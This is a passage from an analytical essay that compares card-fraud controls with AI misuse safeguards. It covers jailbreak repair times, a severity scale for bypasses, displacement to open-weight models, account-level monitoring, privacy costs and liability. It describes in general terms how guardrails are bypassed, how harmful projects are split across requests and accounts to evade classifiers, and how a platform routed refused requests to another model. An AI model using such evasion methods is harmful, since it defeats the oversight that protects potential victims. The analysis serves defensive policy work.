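The rate per attempt also doesn't measure the harm that follows a success. The loss from a stolen card is limited by its balance or credit limit, and the card details become useless once the bank discovers the theft and cancels the card. A prompt that gets past a guardrail can easily be copied, and it works for anyone who has it until the provider repairs the filter.

A gap in a bank's rules is similar to a prompt that gets past a language model's filter, because people can use either one repeatedly and describe it to others. But each use of the gap requires another working card, which someone has to steal or buy, while reusing the prompt requires only an account with the model provider.

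The number of harmful answers from one bypass is roughly:

people who have it × uses per person per day × days until the repair

Suppose 200 people obtain a working method and each uses it five times a day, producing 1,000 harmful answers daily. A repair after one day limits the total to 1,000, while one after three weeks allows 21,000. Both cases count as a single success in the rate per attempt.

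The delay includes the time the provider takes to notice the method, which depends on how widely it has spread. If hundreds of people send nearly the same prompt, the provider has a good chance of spotting it and can close their accounts. A method that one attacker keeps secret gets less use but may work for much longer. The widely shared method probably does more damage if people use it for ordinary malware, but a few dozen answers to one person could be worse if that person is trying to make a biological weapon.

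### How long repairs take

A bank can respond to a new attack on card payments before it retrains its fraud model. If an analyst notices a burst of small purchases from one range of card numbers, the bank can write a rule against them within hours, because a rule needs no training data. Retraining takes longer, since many of the frauds have not yet been disputed and so are not yet labeled as fraud.

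Visa's operations centre takes 17 minutes to identify, assess and resolve even the most complex potential threats, according to the Visa-sponsored Axios article. The article doesn't explain whether this is an average or what counts as resolving a threat. Blocking an attack in progress can be that fast, but fixing the weakness that allowed it, such as a shop without limits on repeated attempts, would normally take longer.

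The clearest recent case for guardrails is a method Amazon researchers found for getting past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, the US government restricted it on June 12, and Anthropic announced a retrained classifier on June 30. If the researchers found the method after the release, Anthropic announced the repair 18 to 21 days after the report. Retraining may have taken less time, because Anthropic was also reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon.

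Nobody could use the method on Fable 5 for most of that period, because Anthropic had suspended the model for everyone. Access returned on July 1, after 19 days. The suspension removed the risk but also blocked all legitimate use. A card network could not stop all payments for 19 days to repair one weakness, and a model provider could not suspend its model for every reported bypass.

The repair also caused more false alarms, which take time to correct. The August update to Fable 5's biology classifier took Anthropic several weeks of work, including consultations with experts. A provider could block the exact wording of a known attack much sooner, but attackers can change the wording just as quickly.

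Anthropic has promised to respond faster to the most severe bypasses, such as one that someone is using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. It plans to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms such a bypass, and a team will monitor the main channels for reports around the clock. The promise includes no deadline for finishing the work.

### Rewards for reports, and a scale for ranking them

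A provider can start fixing a weakness sooner if the person who finds it reports it. Many software companies pay researchers for such reports through bug bounties. Anthropic's earlier bounties tested its classifiers for weapons-related misuse, and in mid-2026 it opened a programme on the platform HackerOne for possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Card networks can't rely on bounties as much, because a card tester who finds a weakly protected shop can profit from it within minutes. A researcher who gets past a guardrail may have no criminal use for the result, so a modest payment and public credit may be enough to persuade them to report it.

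An open programme also attracts reports that vary widely in importance. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a researcher publicly claimed to have broken its safeguards. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that the demonstration got past only the model's own refusals, not the separate classifiers. The company counts a bypass as serious only if it gives meaningful help with high-risk activities. Treating lesser bypasses as emergencies would delay work on more dangerous ones, though someone who wants a model that never ignores its training could reasonably disagree with this threshold.

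Anthropic's draft severity scale is meant to settle these priorities. For each of its four questions, Anthropic describes what leads to a higher or lower score:

| Question | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the attacker gain? | The output speeds up the work of experts | Existing tools do the same, or an expert has to pick out the few useful outputs |
| How many tasks does it work for? | One method works on many targets and kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
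| How easily does it become an attack? | It works at once, with little skill | It needs many attempts and skilled prompting |
| How easily can attackers find it? | It is already public | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted researcher has kept it secret |

The last two questions cover much of what the rate per attempt leaves out. A bypass that took 30 hours to find is hard to discover until someone publishes it, and then anyone can use it. Its severity can therefore rise overnight even if the model and filter stay the same, so a provider that postpones a repair because the method is secret is relying on it staying secret.

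Reviewers can also raise a score if a jailbreak can't be fixed soon, for instance because it exploits one of the model's basic abilities. This is reasonable, since people can use the jailbreak more if it takes longer to fix. Reviewers can do the same if a jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with another known weakness.

### When another model will answer

Blocking a request on one service prevents little harm if the user can get the same answer from another. Let d be the share of blocked attackers who turn to another model, and s the share of the original harm that they can still do with it. The block then prevents this share of the harm:

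1 − d × s

The table assumes that 90% of blocked attackers switch.

| Harm still possible with the other model | Harm prevented by the block |
|---:|---:|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 10% | 91% |

A block can prevent most of the harm even if most attackers switch to another method, provided that method is much weaker. But fraudsters who moved from shops to websites after chip cards arrived had a good alternative, because a stolen card number was still worth money online.

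In the Fable 5 dispute, s was close to 100%, because weaker models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, a Chinese company known for open-weight models, which anyone can download. In biology, assessments by Fable 5's developer suggest that the model could give a malicious user abilities they could not get elsewhere. If that is right, s is much lower and the block is far more useful. Outsiders can't easily check this judgement, and it will hold only until a comparable model without such safeguards appears.

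Anthropic is drafting its severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. If they all treat the same bypasses as urgent, attackers blocked by one provider will have fewer rival services to turn to. This has little effect on open-weight models, because people who run a downloaded model on their own computers can leave out the guardrail, and its developer can't repair copies it doesn't control. Blocking attackers on a hosted model may therefore only delay them until open-weight models catch up, but the delay gives defenders time to fix the flaws those attackers would exploit.

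Honest users also switch models when a filter blocks them. The developer who used an open-weight model to finish his security work after Claude's safeguards stopped him was doing legitimate work, and the block only delayed him. If attackers can switch as easily, the block inconveniences honest users and protects hardly anyone.

Displacement also deprives the provider of information, because an attacker who moves from a hosted service to a downloaded model no longer leaves a record that investigators can examine. Visa can compare fraud in shops with fraud online because both kinds of payment cross its network. But a model provider sees only that someone has stopped sending requests, and that person may have given up or found another model that answered.

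## Patterns that no single request shows

Banks catch many frauds only by comparing one payment with others. Suppose someone spends €60 at an online electronics shop. Plenty of honest customers do the same, so the purchase alone is weak evidence of anything. The evidence grows as the filter compares it with more data:

odds of fraud = base odds × factor 1 × factor 2 × ...

Each factor is how many times more common a finding is among frauds than among legitimate payments. The factors in this table are invented, but the base rate is the European rate, 150 frauds per million payments.

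| Compared with | Finding | Factor | Chance of fraud so far |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Payments in general | €60 at an online electronics shop | 2 | 0.03% |
| The card's history | First online purchase in two years | 5 | 0.15% |
| The device | Never used with this card before | 10 | 1.5% |
| Other cards | The same device tried cards from five other banks in the past hour | 100 | 60% |

Multiplying the factors is correct only if the findings are independent. A customer with a new phone may also be new to online shopping, so a real model has to learn how such findings are correlated.

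The issuer has the card's history, and 3-D Secure can supply details of the device. But when one device is used with six cards from six different banks, each bank sees only an unfamiliar device on one card and can't link it to the other five. A card network or large payment processor that handles all six payments can connect them.

Engineers often store these connections as a graph, in which cards, devices, shops and accounts are points and a line joins any two that appear in the same payment. A device joined to many cards may belong to a fraud ring or to a hotel's front desk. The graph can also show where criminals stole card details. If criminals use 300 cards from 40 banks in May, and all of those cards were used at the same petrol station in March, the station is the likely source. On average, each bank would have issued only seven or eight of those cards.

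### What TREASURE's 111% measures

*TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes a Visa model that processes up to 512 of a card's payments in order, which covers more than two years for most cardholders. The model is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models. Its inputs are five attributes that stay the same for each card and sixteen that change with each payment. Visa doesn't disclose the full list, but its illustrations include the issuing bank, the merchant and the amount.

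The model learned to predict the attributes of the next payment and the network's signals about the current one, such as whether it was approved or declined. Visa used about six billion payments made by 30 million cardholders between September 2020 and November 2022, and kept the last month for testing. The model predicted the next merchant correctly 14% of the time, which is impressive given that Visa has more than 150 million merchants.

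The reported 111% gain is for detecting "abnormal behavior", meaning payments that don't fit the cardholder's usual pattern. On Visa's in-house measure, TREASURE scored 2.12 times as high as the system then in use. Visa doesn't disclose the measure or either system's score, so the figure doesn't mean that the model catches 111% more fraud. If the measure were recall, an increase from 10% to 21% or from 40% to 85% would give roughly this result. The test used stored data, and Visa was still working towards putting the model into service.

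The comparisons within the study are easier to interpret. A version trained only to detect abnormal behaviour scored 1.96 times as high as the existing system, so learning to predict other things contributed little of the gain. Versions built on two older kinds of sequence network scored only 1.40 and 1.44 times as high, which suggests that how the history is processed matters a great deal. These comparisons don't test the value of links between cards, because TREASURE processes each card separately. Yeh and colleagues leave graphs for future work.

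### Lists and alerts shared between banks

Banks and acquirers also warn each other directly. Before accepting a new merchant, acquirers check MATCH, a Mastercard list of merchants that other acquirers have dropped for reasons such as excessive fraud. In the United States, section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects registered financial institutions from liability when they share information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. EU data protection law recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate reason to process personal data, but the processing must be necessary and proportionate. Banks can therefore warn each other about a particular suspect more freely than they can exchange complete customer records.

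*Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (Bourla, 2026) simulated a more limited kind of sharing. Software turned details of each buyer's device, such as its model, browser and screen resolution, into a hash. The simulated banks shared only the hashes and the number of confirmed frauds and legitimate payments for each. The test data contained 300 fraudulent payments by rings that used one device with many cards.

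Sharing between banks helped only a little. When banks confirmed fraud after one day, sharing among ten banks raised the proportion of ring fraud caught by 2.7 percentage points, compared with each bank using only its own history. Sharing between two banks raised it by 1.4 points. The main obstacle was time, because 78% of the ring payments took place before any bank had confirmed a fraud by that ring. With a seven-day confirmation delay, this rose to 89%, and real chargebacks often take weeks. When the rings changed devices, the benefit of sharing disappeared.

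A card network has an advantage here because it sees payments as they happen. One device trying cards from six banks in an hour is suspicious before anyone has disputed a charge. Hashing protects privacy less than Bourla suggests. The hash has to identify the same device each time to be useful, so it may still count as personal data under EU law.

### Projects divided into harmless-looking pieces

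The same arithmetic applies to language models. Suppose that one account in 100,000 belongs to someone planning an attack, and that an attacker is twice as likely as an honest user to send each of 20 requests. One request raises the chance that the user is an attacker to only 0.002%. If the requests are independent, all 20 multiply the odds by about a million and raise the chance to 91%. If the attacker divides them evenly among four accounts, the chance for each account is only about 0.03%.

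Related requests are rarely independent, though. A legitimate virologist may ask all 20 questions for the same reason a weapon maker would. Together, the questions show what the project is but may leave its purpose unclear.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a fraud that was invisible in any single exchange. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people, and Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for the personas. Claude's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-playing or companion app, so a filter strict enough to block these messages would also have blocked honest apps of that kind.

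The studio also divided the work between providers. A small model from another company suggested replies for the real people the studio had hired to make the apps look authentic, and an image-editing model made profile pictures. This isn't unusual. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers may use different models at different points in their work, along with websites and social media accounts.

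### Investigating accounts after the fact

To find such patterns, a provider has to keep records and review them later. Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation to monitor computer use and possible cyberattacks. A model summarises each interaction, and the system then analyses the summaries together to find account-level problems. Investigators also look for unusual spikes in activity and compare the company's data with outside reports. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, they then try to identify who is responsible, ban the accounts involved and use their findings to strengthen the safeguards.

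Leads can come from other companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian scam network that the company began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp. The network used ChatGPT in investment, romance and gambling scams and to impersonate the police. A filter that had to decide within a second could not have waited for that tip.

An investigation can also reveal more than a successful block does. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The classifier couldn't show who was behind the requests, but investigators found that the work was to take place at a military research institute. The requests had come through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform's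 developers had also built a way to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

In two other cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, and the classifier let most of the work through. Anthropic designed the classifier to stop novices from making known weapons, but these projects involved new molecules that could also become medicines. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer such abilities is through programmes for trusted users that use evidence about the account and institution.

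The companies publish some figures on this work:

- Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These were only the cases with enough detail for a thorough analysis.
- OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks disrupted since February 2024.
- Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

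The figures show that the investigations find real misuse, but not what share of it they find. Anthropic also chooses which cases to publish based on how notable or new they are, so the published cases are a poor guide to typical misuse.

Human reviewers can still misjudge a case. In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged an account whose user had described violent scenarios. Staff reviewed and banned the account but didn't tell the police because they saw no "credible and imminent" plan for serious physical harm, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*. In February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI discovered the user's second account only after the police named the suspect.

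### Why bans often fail

A bank verifies its customers before giving them a card, but a chatbot account may need little more than an email address. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform, the operator regained access within days and was using consumer subscriptions under new identities within weeks.

Larger operations keep accounts in reserve. Anthropic reports that operators linked to Alibaba collected Claude's answers to train Alibaba's own models, sending nearly 3 million requests a day at the peak from more than 3,500 accounts. That averages about 850 a day per account, which a busy software agent might send for legitimate reasons. The operation resembles card testing spread over thousands of cards, where a limit on each card does little. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators moved to another. Anthropic therefore tries to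 trace accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one by one.

Resellers cause a different problem by mixing many people's requests in one account. One account that Anthropic investigated served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them used Claude to draft a grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. The account's history didn't show any one person's habits, as a card's history usually does. If the provider bans the account, honest customers lose access along with the suspicious one.

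Stolen access keys are closer to stolen cards, because the provider can compare new activity with the real customer's past use, much as a bank would. In one case, a criminal used a company's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Such comparisons require storing data, which some business customers don't allow. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that checking each interaction and immediately discarding it is not enough to detect misuse spread over many sessions and accounts. Anthropic introduced 30-day data storage with Fable 5, but many customers in regulated industries objected.

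Under the replacement announced in September 2026, customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic and sends warnings to the customer, whose staff can review them. OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*.

Letting customers hold their own records should work well when a bank's employee misuses the model or a thief steals the bank's key, because the bank wants to know about the misuse. It would work badly if the customer were the attacker or a reseller that profits from ignoring misuse, so the provider still has to decide carefully which customers may hold their own records.

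### What AI companies share with each other

The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as suspected attackers, and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the first-stage participants. They may use the information only for safety and security, for example to test models or improve defences.

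Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, among other things, according to its *Progress Update*. The Forum plans to invite other AI developers to take part. It reports concrete improvements at member companies but gives no figures, so it is hard to judge how much the exchange has helped. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026) reports that the three companies also use the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models.

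Companies share some information case by case. Anthropic told other AI companies about the dating-app studio's use of their models, and told Apple and Google how the apps avoided detection in their stores.

A card network such as Visa processes the payments of thousands of banks, while the Forum receives only what a member has already noticed and chosen to share. Its alerts therefore come with the same delay that limited the benefit of sharing in Bourla's simulation. However, a jailbreak alert may stay useful for longer than a device hash, because other companies can fix the weakness no matter who might exploit it next.

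Legal risk also discourages sharing. The Forum designed its system to comply with antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. The Forum warns that companies will share less if they fear penalties or lawsuits, so it wants to keep voluntary exchanges separate from any legal duty to report incidents. A company could then warn its peers without triggering that duty.

### The case against pooled monitoring

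A system that searched conversations across providers would find more harmful projects split into separate requests, but it would also be a powerful surveillance tool. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US civil liberties group, points out that people ask chatbots how to get abortion pills, protect themselves at a protest or escape an abusive partner. Some people won't ask these questions if they expect someone to read them.

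Users often don't know who can read their conversations. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared the published policies of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. All five providers reserve the right to have people read conversations, but only Gemini warns users about this in the chat interface. Reviewed conversations can remain in storage for up to three years after the user deletes them. One provider may keep safety scores for seven years, according to IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*.

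Records kept for safety can also serve other purposes. The EFF warns that the police eventually seek any large store of personal data. Police have already demanded that search companies identify everyone who typed a particular phrase, and a pooled archive of conversations would make such searches far more revealing. After Tumbler Ridge, The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026) noted that AI companies might face more pressure to give authorities private conversations. Canada's privacy commissioner said the case raised the question of what duty to disclose companies should have, according to Narcity's *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds*.

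Anthropic shared the findings of its investigation into the chikungunya platform with government authorities, though it doesn't assert that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm. It also considers the secrets that researchers inadvertently reveal to be useful for defence and, in extreme cases, law enforcement. A safety team that uses customers' conversations this way is doing something close to intelligence work, without the oversight that a public agency would normally have.

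People planning serious harm are so rare that even an accurate monitor would flag mostly innocent users. If six providers acted on the same list, one company's mistake could lock an innocent person out of all six services.

Defenders of monitoring reply that companies can share a jailbreak without sharing honest users' conversations, and that automated summaries, storage limits and customer-held records reduce how much staff have to read. They add that without later checks, providers would have to rely more on strict real-time filters, which block many honest users. These arguments are good for monitoring within one service but weaker for pooling data across companies, because an agreement about permitted uses doesn't stop a court from ordering the companies to hand it over.

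More protections would help. The EFF asks providers to fight bulk demands in court, warn users before complying with a legal demand and publish how many demands they receive. Christakis proposes telling users when a conversation goes to human review, where feasible, and offering a "Sealed Mode" for sensitive subjects, with strict storage limits and very little human access. He intends these measures to preserve safety monitoring but says they need testing. An attacker could describe a harmful project as a health question, so a sealed mode would still need some automatic checks.

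Payment records are also sensitive, since they can reveal a visit to a clinic or a donation to a mosque. But they mostly show what someone did, while a conversation can reveal what they fear or are considering. A bank also needs records to move money and settle disputes, whereas a chatbot can answer a question without keeping it. US law has also treated the two differently. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a customer's records held by a bank, although Congress later added some protection. The EFF argues that conversations with chatbots deserve the same protection as letters and emails, which the government generally needs a warrant to read.

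Most cardholders want the bank to watch for unusual payments because they are the likely victims of fraud. A chatbot provider, however, monitors its users as possible offenders, who benefit only indirectly, when it catches someone else. Providers therefore have a much stronger case for sharing attack methods than for sharing lists of suspected people. If they do share such lists, each entry should have a stated reason, an expiry date and a way to appeal.

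## Who pays for a wrong decision and whether it can be undone

Consumer law and the card networks' rules determine in advance who bears the loss when a bank approves a fraudulent card payment. These rules affect how strictly each company filters, because a company has little reason to prevent losses that fall on someone else.

### How card rules assign a fraud loss

The cardholder usually pays little or nothing. Under the US statute that OpenJurist reproduces, a credit card customer owes at most $50 for unauthorized use. For debit cards, the federal regulation in the eCFR sets the same limit if the customer reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of noticing. A customer who waits longer can owe up to $500, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*.

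The issuer refunds the customer and may then reclaim the money through a chargeback. Whether it can do this for a fraud depends largely on which side failed to use the safer technology. The acquirer normally passes the chargeback on to the merchant, and bears the loss itself if the merchant has gone out of business.

| Fraud | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|
| Someone uses a counterfeit copy of a chip card at a shop without a chip reader | The shop |
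| Someone copies a card that never had a chip | The issuer |
| Someone buys online with stolen card details, without 3-D Secure | The shop |
| Someone buys online with stolen card details and passes the issuer's 3-D Secure check | The issuer |

In October 2015, the card networks introduced what they call a liability shift for counterfeit cards in US shops. A shop could keep its old terminal, but it then risked paying for fraud that a chip reader would have stopped. EU law uses a similar incentive. If a bank doesn't require strong customer authentication, its customer owes nothing for an unauthorized payment unless the customer acted fraudulently.

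### Penalties for too much fraud

A shop whose payments are all authenticated has less reason to look for fraud, because the issuer bears most of the loss. The networks therefore also penalise merchants and acquirers with too much of it. Visa calculates a monthly ratio for online and other remote payments:

(fraud reports + disputes) / settled payments

The formula does not depend on who bore the loss. One fraudulent payment can also count twice, once when the issuer reports it and again when the customer disputes it. The table gives the thresholds in force since April 1, 2026, and the fees listed in PayPal's *Spring 2026 Release Guide* (2026).

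| Who exceeds the threshold | Ratio | Fee per fraud report or dispute |
|---|---:|---:|
| Acquirer, "above standard" | 0.5% to under 0.7% | $4 |
| Acquirer, "excessive" | 0.7% or more | $8 |
| Merchant, "excessive" | 1.5% or more | $8 |

In most regions, these thresholds apply only once fraud reports and disputes reach 1,500 a month. The merchant threshold was 2.2% until April in North America, the EU and Asia-Pacific, and remains 2.2% in Central and Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Merchants don't pay for a first breach within 12 months, according to Checkout.com's help page *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*.

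A shop that settles 100,000 online payments a month pays no fee for 1,499 fraud reports and disputes, but with one more, its ratio reaches 1.5% and it owes $12,000. A shop just below the limit therefore has a strong reason to turn away customers it has doubts about. A shop can also owe fees because of its acquirer's other clients. If the acquirer exceeds its own limit, the fees apply to every merchant with a ratio of 0.5% or more.

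Mastercard gives shops more credit for authentication. According to Justt's *Mastercard GMAP*, a merchant enters the network's fraud programme only if it meets all of these conditions in a month:

- It has at least 1,000 online transactions.
- Its fraud chargebacks total at least $50,000.
- Its fraud chargebacks number at least 0.5% of the previous month's transactions.
- It uses 3-D Secure for less than a required share of payments, roughly 10%.

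In Payplug's *Mastercard Risk Compliance Programs*, the fines rise from nothing in the first month to €500 in the second and €100,000 a month from the nineteenth. A revised programme that takes effect on April 1, 2027 will count fraud reports and non-fraud chargebacks together, for both merchants and acquirers, according to IXOPAY's *Mastercard GMAP* (2026).

Neither network's ratio includes the honest customers a merchant turns away. A merchant can improve its ratio by blocking more orders, and its only penalty for blocking honest customers is the lost sales.

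### The UK's refunds for scam victims

Customers who are tricked into making a bank transfer can't use a chargeback. The industry calls these frauds authorised push payment (APP) scams, and the UK is the only country that makes banks refund the victims, according to Seers, a Reuters journalist. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, describes the rules in force since October 7, 2024:

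- The sending and receiving banks each pay half of the refund.
- The maximum refund is £85,000 per claim. The original figure was £415,000, but the regulator reduced it after the industry objected, according to The Paypers.
- The sending bank must normally pay within five business days, though it can pause the clock to gather information.
- It may deduct up to £100, and may refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a clear warning. Neither exception applies if the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the scam harder to resist.
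- The rules exclude international transfers, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and disputes about poor goods.

The regulator, the PSR (2026), reports that victims recovered 88% of the money they lost to qualifying scams over the first 18 months. It has seen no sign that guaranteed refunds make customers careless, as critics had warned, and banks rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care. The 3% figure also depends on how strict the banks are. One firm rejected more than 25% of its claims on this ground and others rejected none, according to Frontier Economics' presentation of the results, *Independent evaluation of the PSR’s APP scam policies* (2026).

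It is harder to tell whether the rules reduced fraud. Frontier Economics compared scams from April to December 2023 with scams after the rules began. Annual losses fell by £73 million, or 21%, and fell most at the banks that had the most fraud before. Frontier treats this pattern as evidence that the rules caused the fall, but banks with unusually high fraud in one period tend to have less in the next anyway, which weakens that evidence.

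Some of the fraud may also have moved to international scams, which the rules don't cover. Losses from those scams rose by £39 million a year. If the rules caused all of that increase, it offset 53% of the saving and left a net saving of £34 million.

UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, reports that scam losses rose by 19% in 2025 on its own figures. It counts cases when banks close them, and includes business and international payments. Frontier counts scams by the date of payment and includes only those reported within six months, so it misses many romance and investment scams that victims discover later. Losses rose again in the first half of 2026, by 22% to £316 million, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). The rules have clearly returned more money to victims, but any reduction in fraud may have been temporary.

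Frontier estimates the short-term net benefit at £17–29 million, according to the PSR. This estimate presumably leaves out most of the harm from delayed payments, because banks gave Frontier no comparable data on false positives or on how many legitimate payments they held. One bank told Frontier it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before".

### How a share of the loss changes the threshold

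Under the expected-cost rule, a bank should block a payment when the probability of fraud exceeds F / (F + L), where F is the cost of a wrong block and L the loss from a missed fraud. In practice, a bank counts only the part of each cost that it bears. If it bears a share k of the cost of a wrong block and a share s of the fraud loss, its threshold is:

k × F / (k × F + s × L)

Suppose a bank mistakenly blocks a customer's £1,000 transfer. The mistake costs the bank £10 and the customer £30.

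| Share of the scam loss that the sending bank bears | It blocks when the chance of a scam exceeds |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | Never |
| 25% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 68% | 1.4% |
| 100% | 1.0% |

If the bank counted everyone's costs, its threshold would be 40 / 1,040, or 3.8%. The bank bears a quarter of the cost of a wrong block, so it would choose this threshold on its own only if it also bore a quarter of the scam loss. If it bore half the scam loss, it would also block payments with a 2.0% to 3.8% chance of being a scam, and those blocks would do more harm than good. If it bore none of the scam loss, it would let every scam through.

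The UK rules raised some banks' share of the losses from outgoing scam payments and lowered others'. Banks that had never refunded customers moved from the top row of the table to the 50% row. Others had signed a voluntary code and were already refunding 68% of scam losses in 2023. Sharing the cost gave these banks a reason to become slightly more lenient with outgoing payments, a possibility that Frontier Economics acknowledges. Both groups had generally paid nothing for scam payments that their own account holders received, and now they pay half, which gave them all a new reason to look for accounts that collect stolen money.

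### What money can repair

A chargeback restores the cardholder's money, but the thief keeps the goods and the shop or the issuer pays for them. This arrangement works because each loss is small, known in amount and can be spread over many customers. At the European fraud rate of 0.033%, covering all card fraud would cost about 3 cents per €100 of spending. Even in payments, a refund doesn't repair all the harm. In a survey that Frontier used, 85% of scam victims reported long-term effects.

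A model provider can close a user's account, but it can't take back the answers the user already has. If a criminal attacks a hospital with ransomware written by a model, the hospital may have no account to credit, no contract with the provider and no procedure for disputing the answer. A wrong refusal is usually easier to correct because the provider can still answer later, but even an hour's delay may be too long for a security team in the middle of an attack.

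Some misuse causes losses that can be refunded. If a scammer uses a chatbot to deceive a UK bank customer, the banks that sent and received the payment share the refund, and the AI company pays nothing. Banks already object to the same arrangement with social media and telephone companies. Business Quarter reports that 58% of scam cases in the first half of 2026 began on online platforms and 16% through telecommunications, and that the banks want both industries to contribute to the cost of preventing fraud.

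### Why AI companies filter without chargebacks

AI companies filter partly because of new laws. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company can be penalised under both laws for poor safety practices, but neither requires it to compensate victims of misuse.

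Victims can still sue under general law. In a US negligence case, the hospital would have to show that the provider failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. A court might decide that the criminal's deliberate act broke the causal link between the provider's failure and the harm.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A company remains fully liable for a defect even if someone else's actions contributed to the damage, and a court can presume a causal link if the link is likely but excessively difficult to prove. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so it would help an injured patient but not the hospital.

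So far, the best-known lawsuits about chatbots concern harm to users. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in 2025 after his suicide, and his conversations with ChatGPT were central evidence. People harmed by someone else's misuse of a chatbot would rarely have access to the conversations.

Contracts do little for outside victims because they mainly divide responsibility between the provider and its customers. A provider's terms prohibit misuse and let it close accounts, while a shop that puts a chatbot on its website may require that the bot not give shoppers dangerous instructions.

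Governments and public opinion can penalize a model developer faster than courts can. Anthropic had to withdraw Claude Fable 5 for 19 days after the US government restricted it, and nobody had to prove that an answer had caused damage. Strict filters also harm a developer's reputation when users complain about refusals, and those users can move to a competitor.

Companies also follow their own safety policies. Anthropic introduced its weapons classifiers in 2025 as a precaution under such a policy, before it had established that the model was dangerous enough to require them. Such a policy can take effect earlier than liability, which requires a victim. But a company can rewrite its policy, and its competitors don't have to adopt one.

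### Would payment-style liability work for AI?

The main argument for making AI companies pay is that they control the filter. A company that has to pay for some of the harm has a reason to look for misuse and fix weaknesses, and lawmakers don't have to tell it which classifier to use. There is some evidence for this from the UK, where receiving banks strengthened their checks on accounts that might collect stolen money after they became liable for half of each refund. Several firms told Frontier that the potential losses had motivated their investment.

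Proving the cause of a loss would be much harder for model misuse than for payments. A bank transfer has a known sender, receiver and amount, so the UK can divide a loss without deciding which bank was at fault. An attack on a hospital might combine code from two models, a free tool and the criminal's own work. Even complete records wouldn't show what would have happened without a particular model. If that model's help raised the chance of a successful attack from 10% to 15%, its help would account for a third of the successful attacks, but each one would more likely than not have succeeded anyway. Under the usual standard of proof in civil cases, the provider would therefore not have to pay for any of them.

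Liability also works less well when the harm is very large. The UK's cap on refunds keeps them affordable, but a bank has no financial reason to prevent the part of a loss above the cap. Even without a cap, a company can't pay more than it has. A provider worth $100 billion can't pay for $1 trillion of damage, so liability alone would give it too little reason to prevent the worst disasters.

For smaller harms, liability could make filters too strict. A provider that wrongly refuses a biologist's question loses little, perhaps part of a subscription, so k is small in the formula, but the biologist may lose days of work. If lawmakers raise s without raising k, the provider's threshold falls below the level that is best for everyone. The provider may also refuse to serve whole groups of customers, as some UK stakeholders fear banks will do, although Frontier considers that risk limited. Any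 liability rule should therefore require providers to measure and publish false refusals, which the UK did not require of its banks.

The liability shift for chip readers would be the easiest payment rule to adapt. Lawmakers could specify a few basic safeguards, such as screening for weapons requests and repairing reported bypasses within a fixed time. Providers would face only ordinary negligence claims unless they lacked these safeguards, in which case they would have to prove that their model didn't contribute to the harm. A business customer that asked to switch off a guardrail could accept the liability in return, as a shop does when it skips authentication.

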